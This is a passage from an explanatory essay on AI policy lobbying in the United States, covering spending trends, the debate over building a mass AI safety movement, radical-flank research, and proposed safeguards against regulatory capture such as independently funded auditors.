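| 2026 | No full-year figure yet | Federal frontier safety bills; election spending | Data centres; copyright; military use of AI |

The number of organisations employing these lobbyists rose from just over 300 in 2022 to more than 1,000 in 2025. Other counts are lower or cover fewer years. For 2023, Henshall (2024), writing in TIME, reported 451 organisations, while The Hill reported an earlier Public Citizen count of 566. For 2025, *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*, an article by the watchdog OpenSecrets published in Truthout, reported 774. The totals differ, but all of these sources describe a sharp rise in 2023.

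Spending is harder to measure, because lobbying firms don't have to report how much of a client's fee was for AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* counted almost $130 million in fees in 2025 from filings that mentioned AI or related technologies, excluding spending on companies' own lobbying staff. Oprysko (2026), in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*, reported more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36 per cent from a year earlier. That implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, which is more than the $37.2 million that the earlier analysis reported as a quarterly record at the end of that year. The two analyses must have counted differently, so their figures can't be combined into one series.

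Companies' own totals are easier to compare, although they cover all of a company's lobbying. OpenAI spent $380,000 in 2023, its first year of lobbying, according to *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (PYMNTS). Quartz (2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026 OpenAI spent $1.2 million and Anthropic $1.97 million. In the third quarter, those two companies and the chip maker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million in total, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (Project On Government Oversight, 2026). *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million.

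### Why the lobbying grew

AI lobbying was flat from 2020 to 2022 and then rose by two-thirds in 2023, before any state legislature had debated a bill like SB 1047. Safety campaigns that year consisted mostly of open letters and warnings. Those warnings and the rise in lobbying both followed the release of ChatGPT, which made officials, campaigners and companies take AI seriously at about the same time. Both could therefore have increased together even if neither affected the other.

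The lobbying also grew fastest in industries that safety campaigners had mostly ignored. According to OpenSecrets, the number of clients lobbying on AI rose by 44 per cent overall between 2023 and 2024, but by 64 per cent in health care and 96 per cent in finance, insurance and property. Tanglis and O'Grady found that the American Hospital Association and Walmart each had 28 AI lobbyists in 2025. Requiring frontier developers to test their models would cost a hospital or a supermarket very little.

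Higher total spending doesn't necessarily mean more opposition to safety rules, because some of the money came from groups that want stricter rules for AI companies. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, and a songwriters' society paid outside lobbying firms more than Anthropic did. Anthropic also lobbies on AI safety standards, as well as export controls and cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

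In Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025), lobbyists gave other reasons for the boom: chip exports, data centres, energy costs and the number of different state bills. The number of lobbyists who mentioned data centres rose from 68 in 2022 to more than 400 in 2025, which could account for about 15 per cent of the rise in AI lobbyists if all the additional lobbyists were new to AI. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) linked $20 million of spending by 11 technology companies and their trade associations in early 2026 to defeats in court.

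Many of the new AI lobbyists had probably already been lobbying on other issues. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of federal lobbyists working on AI rose by 2,238, while the total number rose by only 1,036. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress told Bloomberg Government that anyone who had lobbied on technology policy had probably rebranded as an AI lobbyist. Similarly, Kerr and colleagues found that most of the companies that responded in the visa case already had lobbyists.

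The best evidence that safety campaigns provoked opposition comes from the opponents. When Leading the Future launched in August 2025, its leaders said that a "vast force" was trying to slow AI down and "erect a patchwork of regulation", according to Fortune (2025). New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act two months earlier, and California's was considering SB 53. But a new political group has good reason to exaggerate its opponents' strength to donors. The "patchwork" also included many laws unrelated to catastrophic risk, and technology companies had already spent years asking Congress to override state privacy laws.

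Safety campaigns probably caused only a small part of AI lobbying overall, but a much larger part of the organised opposition to frontier safety laws. Federal lobbying figures can't be used to measure that larger part, because the main bills were in the states. A better test would use state records to compare what developers covered by SB 1047 spent in Sacramento before and after February 2024 with what other technology companies spent. If spending rose by $2 million at each covered company and $1.5 million at each of the others, the bill would account for about $500,000 of the rise at each covered company. That estimate might be too low, because some of the other companies may have lobbied out of fear that later laws would cover them.

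Industry spending has also provoked spending by the other side. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that by early November 2026, super PACs that favoured AI safety or opposed AI companies had spent $44.4 million on the elections, compared with $27.9 million from the industry's side. Much of that $44.4 million might have stayed out of politics if the industry super PAC Leading the Future had not got involved.

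### The case against a mass movement

If campaigns provoke some of the opposition, how they are run may matter. Leicht's September 2025 essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* gives the most detailed argument for restraint. At the time, several groups were trying to turn public unease about AI into an organised movement, an effort Leicht thought would probably do more harm than good.

Part of Leicht's argument is that a movement needs a simple, unchanging demand, as the British campaign to leave the European Union had, but AI policy must change with the technology to be useful. Leicht thinks a movement built a few years ago around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would now be stuck with an unworkable demand. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because they could see from the number of deaths what still needed doing, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of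 an AI catastrophe.

Leicht also expected people with other causes to take over the movement. Most people who dislike AI worry about jobs, the environment or the power of large companies, and a movement would need them in order to grow large. Their causes are easier to campaign on, so they would end up setting its direction. Politicians could then satisfy the movement with rules that did nothing about catastrophic risk.

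The movement could also look like astroturfing, paid campaigning that poses as a spontaneous public response. Public anger helped to defeat the federal moratorium in 2025, and Leicht thinks it worked because senators believed it was genuine. If safety donors had organised that anger, supporters of the moratorium could have dismissed all of it, including the anger of people no donor had ever contacted.

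Expert advocates could suffer too, because few people know the field well enough to tell a protest group from a research institute, especially if both have the same funders. The worst behaviour of one would therefore damage the other. Leicht would prefer a variety of smaller groups that each speak for a real constituency, such as Encode for young people and other groups for artists and workers.

Leicht took the argument further in *Seductive Salience* (April 2026), predicting that once AI is a major election issue, voters will judge AI bills by how they feel about the economy or the president. Publicity works well for stopping a proposal, because opponents only have to agree on what they dislike, but it works badly for writing precise rules. Leicht therefore wants companies and safety advocates to settle frontier safety quietly. Companies that refuse to compromise force advocates to seek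 publicity, and may get much worse rules as a result. Leicht is troubled by the democratic objection to keeping such decisions away from voters, but would let elected officials try to find a solution first.

### The case for open campaigning

Safety advocates working quietly helped to shape President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump rescinded, and parts of the EU's AI Act, which the EU has since delayed. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes these setbacks as one reason some advocates now want public pressure to support their work.

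Some advocates think the field should reverse its staffing ratio of about three researchers for every advocate working on US policy. In their view, the basic problem is already clear. A company that releases a dangerous model early keeps most of the profit and bears only a small part of the harm. More research won't change that incentive, but a law might. These advocates would accept almost any rule that made a developer get a second opinion from an insurer, auditor or regulator before releasing a billion-dollar model. They also think waiting is risky because dangerous systems could arrive before the research is finished.

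They disagree with Leicht most on this point. If almost any outside check would help, publicity is worth having even when it produces clumsy laws. But Leicht thinks a badly designed rule could make matters worse, for example by leading companies to keep their most capable models for internal use, where outsiders know less about them. If publicity doubles a bill's chance of passing, it is worth having as long as the resulting law gives at least half as much protection as the one experts would have negotiated. If the law does more harm than good, publicity is a mistake however much it improves the odds.

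ControlAI, a group that campaigns for binding rules on superintelligence, cites its work in Britain as proof that people will listen to a direct warning. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, says the group briefed more than 150 lawmakers in just over a year and that 112 backed its campaign. That is a good result for a small group, but backing a campaign is much easier for a lawmaker than voting for a law that companies oppose.

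PauseAI wants to halt the development of the most advanced AI. Felix de Simone, an organising director at its American branch, told Transformer that a pause is already popular with the public and that the group's job is to turn this support into action. He learned from his previous work on environmental policy that campaigners should not trust an industry or let it frame the debate. He also wants to avoid a partisan divide like the one over climate change, so PauseAI tries to appeal to both parties.

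Public support for a policy does not always lead to activism. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* describes experiments in several countries with political messages about the economic effects of AI and automation. The messages moved people's policy preferences in the expected direction but made them less willing to take part in political action. Warnings about catastrophe might have a different effect, but the result is a reason to doubt that explaining the problem is enough to start a movement.

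### What public attention does to business power

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper compared how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan set their rules on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against the wishes of its managers. Managers wanted different rules in different countries, and they mostly got them regardless of which party governed. Few voters cared about takeovers, so politicians had little reason to learn the subject and deferred to the managers' expertise. Executives had less success on their own pay, an issue that angered voters and that newspapers covered heavily.

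Culpepper found that business is strongest when policy is settled quietly, which is a problem for anyone who wants to settle frontier safety that way. New York's law lost its ban on releasing dangerous models in negotiations after both houses had voted. The federal moratorium, by contrast, failed in a very public fight. Leicht answers that AI safety groups have money, good ideas and friends in government, so they are not in the position of a small charity facing the tobacco industry. That is partly true, but the same groups could not save the ban in New York.

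Public attention can also hurt those who want regulation, as it did when the Federal Trade Commission tried to restrict advertising to children. Attention weakens business mainly when voters already disagree with business, and polls suggest that most voters disagree with it on AI.

### Moderates and their radical flank

Large movements usually include people who block roads, damage property or make demands that most supporters reject. Their presence can make others more or less receptive to the movement's moderates, which is called the radical flank effect.

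In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. They ran two online experiments on 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group, whose description stayed the same, and a second group that was either moderate or radical. When the second group used radical tactics, people supported the first group more, because it seemed less extreme by comparison. Radical aims without radical tactics did not have this effect.

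A study of real protests found something similar. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the motorway around London in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were more likely to have grown more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The study had no comparison group that missed the protests, so other news that week could explain some of the change.

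Other research found that extreme tactics harm the cause itself. Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran six experiments, published in 2020, on movements ranging from animal rights to opposition to abortion. Blocking highways and vandalism lowered support for the movement in all six experiments and for its cause in five. Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972, and found that the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 per cent in counties near nonviolent protests. Wasow used rainfall to separate the effect of violence from other differences between places, and estimated that violent protests in 1968 moved 1.5 to 7.9 per cent of white voters towards the Republicans.

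These results are compatible, because a radical group can make a moderate organisation more popular while making their shared cause less popular. The harm to the cause probably matters more, since a safety campaign needs votes for a bill more than it needs people to like a particular charity. There are exceptions. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, who co-wrote the Just Stop Oil study, told Transformer that Insulate Britain's roadblocks were unpopular but drew attention to home insulation. More moderate groups then won policy changes.

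The first violent incidents linked to AI have already happened. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home and two others shot at his door within days, according to jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots*. In Indiana, someone fired 13 shots at the home of a councilman who had approved a data centre. Many safety advocates condemned the attacks on Altman at once, and PauseAI forbids its members to break the law.

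Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates, but only if the public can tell the two groups apart, and doubts that it can in AI. The experiments support that worry, since participants were told plainly that the groups were different. Moderates can make the difference clearer by keeping separate names, staff and funders, and by condemning violence before a reporter asks them to.

### How Leicht's predictions turned out

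The prediction that other causes would take over has held up best. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill to halt data centre construction, which Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, called "bad policy and worse politics". Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* judged that traditional safety concerns were "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI. But those concerns had not disappeared. A reader discussing *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply to Leicht, pointed out that the bill would also ban exports of advanced chips to countries without AI safety laws.

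By the November elections, data centres were the most visible AI issue. Gage cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but the question combined the two, so it doesn't show how many voters were thinking about catastrophic risk. Some campaigners welcome this mixing of issues. In *I was Zohran’s campaign manager*, themayadecline (2026) wants the safety movement to treat lost jobs, denied health benefits and chatbots in schools as parts of one fight against corporate power. themayadecline advises Guardrails Alliance, which spent money against candidates whom Leading the Future supported.

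It is less clear that safety campaigners caused any of this. People would have objected to data centres even if nobody had warned about superintelligence. Leicht concedes that Sanders's wing of the Democratic Party would have turned against AI anyway. The prediction was right about where public anger would go, but that is weak evidence that building a movement influenced its direction.

Opponents also alleged astroturfing, as Leicht expected. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that several Trump officials attacked effective altruism in September 2026. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, says industry insiders were promoting social media accounts that called warnings about AI a paid influence campaign. Johnston runs one of the groups that OpenAI subpoenaed, so the account is not neutral, but Johnston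 acknowledges that many well-funded groups are trying to publicise AI risk.

The accusation does not seem to have worked. In a Politico poll that Forlini cites, 63 per cent of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called the ideology of effective altruism "dangerous". According to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), by mid-October he had the job of setting up a system for reporting AI incidents, which was one of the safety movement's main demands. AI incidents during the year probably changed more minds than any campaign did, so the attacks might have worked better in a year with fewer incidents.

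Expert advocates do not appear to have lost their influence either. Since Leicht's essay, California and New York have enacted frontier safety laws, and members of Congress have proposed federal audits. The experts might have won more without the protests, but there is no obvious sign of that. Expert groups have changed their demands several times, while PauseAI still wants a pause. Leicht predicted this rigidity, although PauseAI's members would say they have kept the demand because it is still right.

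### Choices and their costs

Campaigners may provoke less opposition by asking for a narrow rule, which threatens fewer companies. If organising a lobby has a fixed cost, a rule that costs companies little may also pass before the industry thinks it worth fighting. This advantage is smaller than it was in 2023 because the AI industry has already paid for its lobby, and trade associations fought even a bill as narrow as SB 53. A narrow rule now helps mainly by leaving most companies with nothing to lose, so the industry's lobby has fewer allies.

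A narrow demand also attracts fewer allies. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration (2026)* drew a wide coalition around general principles, including the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Future of Life Institute and PauseAI. Such a coalition could help to stop a federal ban on state laws, since every member has something to protect, but its members would find it much harder to agree on how to audit a model. It would make sense to use broad coalitions for defence and narrower ones for writing new rules.

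A rule that spares or helps some companies can split the industry. Car makers helped environmentalists defeat the refiners over sulphur in petrol, and Anthropic's support made SB 53 harder to portray as an attack on AI. But a company ally will want changes to the bill. Campaigners should decide beforehand which clauses they will not give up, because by the final week of a legislative session they will be afraid of losing the ally.

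Opposition from employees can also divide a company. Hashim and Irwin report that Greg Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation to Leading the Future after a backlash from OpenAI's staff. AI researchers are scarce and can easily find other jobs, so their employers have reason to listen. But staff who speak out can lose their jobs, and campaigners who encourage them should be ready to help with legal costs.

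Timing also matters, because after a serious incident legislators want to act and companies find it hard to say that nothing is wrong. The American drug law of 1962 is an example. Senator Estes Kefauver had spent years investigating the drug industry, and his bill was in trouble until the public learned that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused thousands of birth defects abroad. Both houses then passed it unanimously. The law's main new requirement, that companies prove their drugs worked, had little to do with thalidomide but was already in the bill.

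Campaigners who want to use such a moment need a finished bill and sponsors from both parties before it comes. Waiting for an incident means accepting the harm it does, and the first serious one might be too large to recover from. An incident could also lead legislators to focus on the wrong problem. After a cyberattack, they might pass good rules on hacking and none on biological weapons.

Company money, such as Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action, helps safety groups counter the industry's spending but makes it easier to accuse them of working for a competitor. The risk is greatest when the donor's interests differ from the public's, for example over whether a law should make Anthropic liable for a catastrophe. The adviser to Guardrails Alliance thinks campaigners should not expect OpenAI or Anthropic to be allies once strong limits on their power are at stake. A group that takes the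 money could disclose it, limit it to a fixed share of the budget, and publish where it disagrees with the donor. Publishing disagreements would be the most convincing of these steps, because the group could lose the next gift by doing so.

After a law passes, its supporters still have to defend it against an industry that still employs lobbyists. California and New York need officials who will read the safety frameworks and penalise false ones, and somebody has to notice if a legislature cuts those officials' budget or postpones a deadline. This work is dull and gets little publicity, and Culpepper found that business is strongest in this kind of quiet politics. A campaign that plans to spend $10 million on passing a law would therefore be wise to keep a few million for the years afterwards.

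### Safeguards against capture

Some reforms would make capture harder no matter who lobbies. Wei and colleagues recommended more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding for AI research and policy work, stricter transparency and ethics rules, better access for civil society, and procedural safeguards.

Technical staff let an agency check a company's claims. They are hard to hire because most people who understand frontier models can earn far more at a developer. Many will have worked for one or hope to, which gives them a reason to be lenient. Requiring officials to wait two years before joining a company they regulated would reduce that temptation but also put off some good candidates.

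Researchers need money and computing power that a developer cannot take away. A government could charge large developers a levy and have an independent body decide who receives it, so the industry would pay for research without choosing the researchers. The same arrangement would help with safety donors, who also tend to fund people who agree with them.

Who pays the auditors matters even more. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that checked their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited then polluted less. Rechecking AI audits would be harder, because judging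 whether a model is dangerous is much harder than measuring smoke. But a state could still assign AI auditors and pay them from a common fund, and Illinois, which lets developers choose their own, could start there.

A public advocate could represent people who have no lobbyist. Most American states already have an office that argues for customers when an electricity company wants to raise its prices, and Nader wanted something similar for consumers in general. An AI advocate could question developers' evidence when New York's new office writes rules, or when a federal agency decides which auditors to license. The advocate would need a budget that legislators could not easily cut after industry complained, and a right to see confidential test results so that it did not have to rely on what developers chose to publish.
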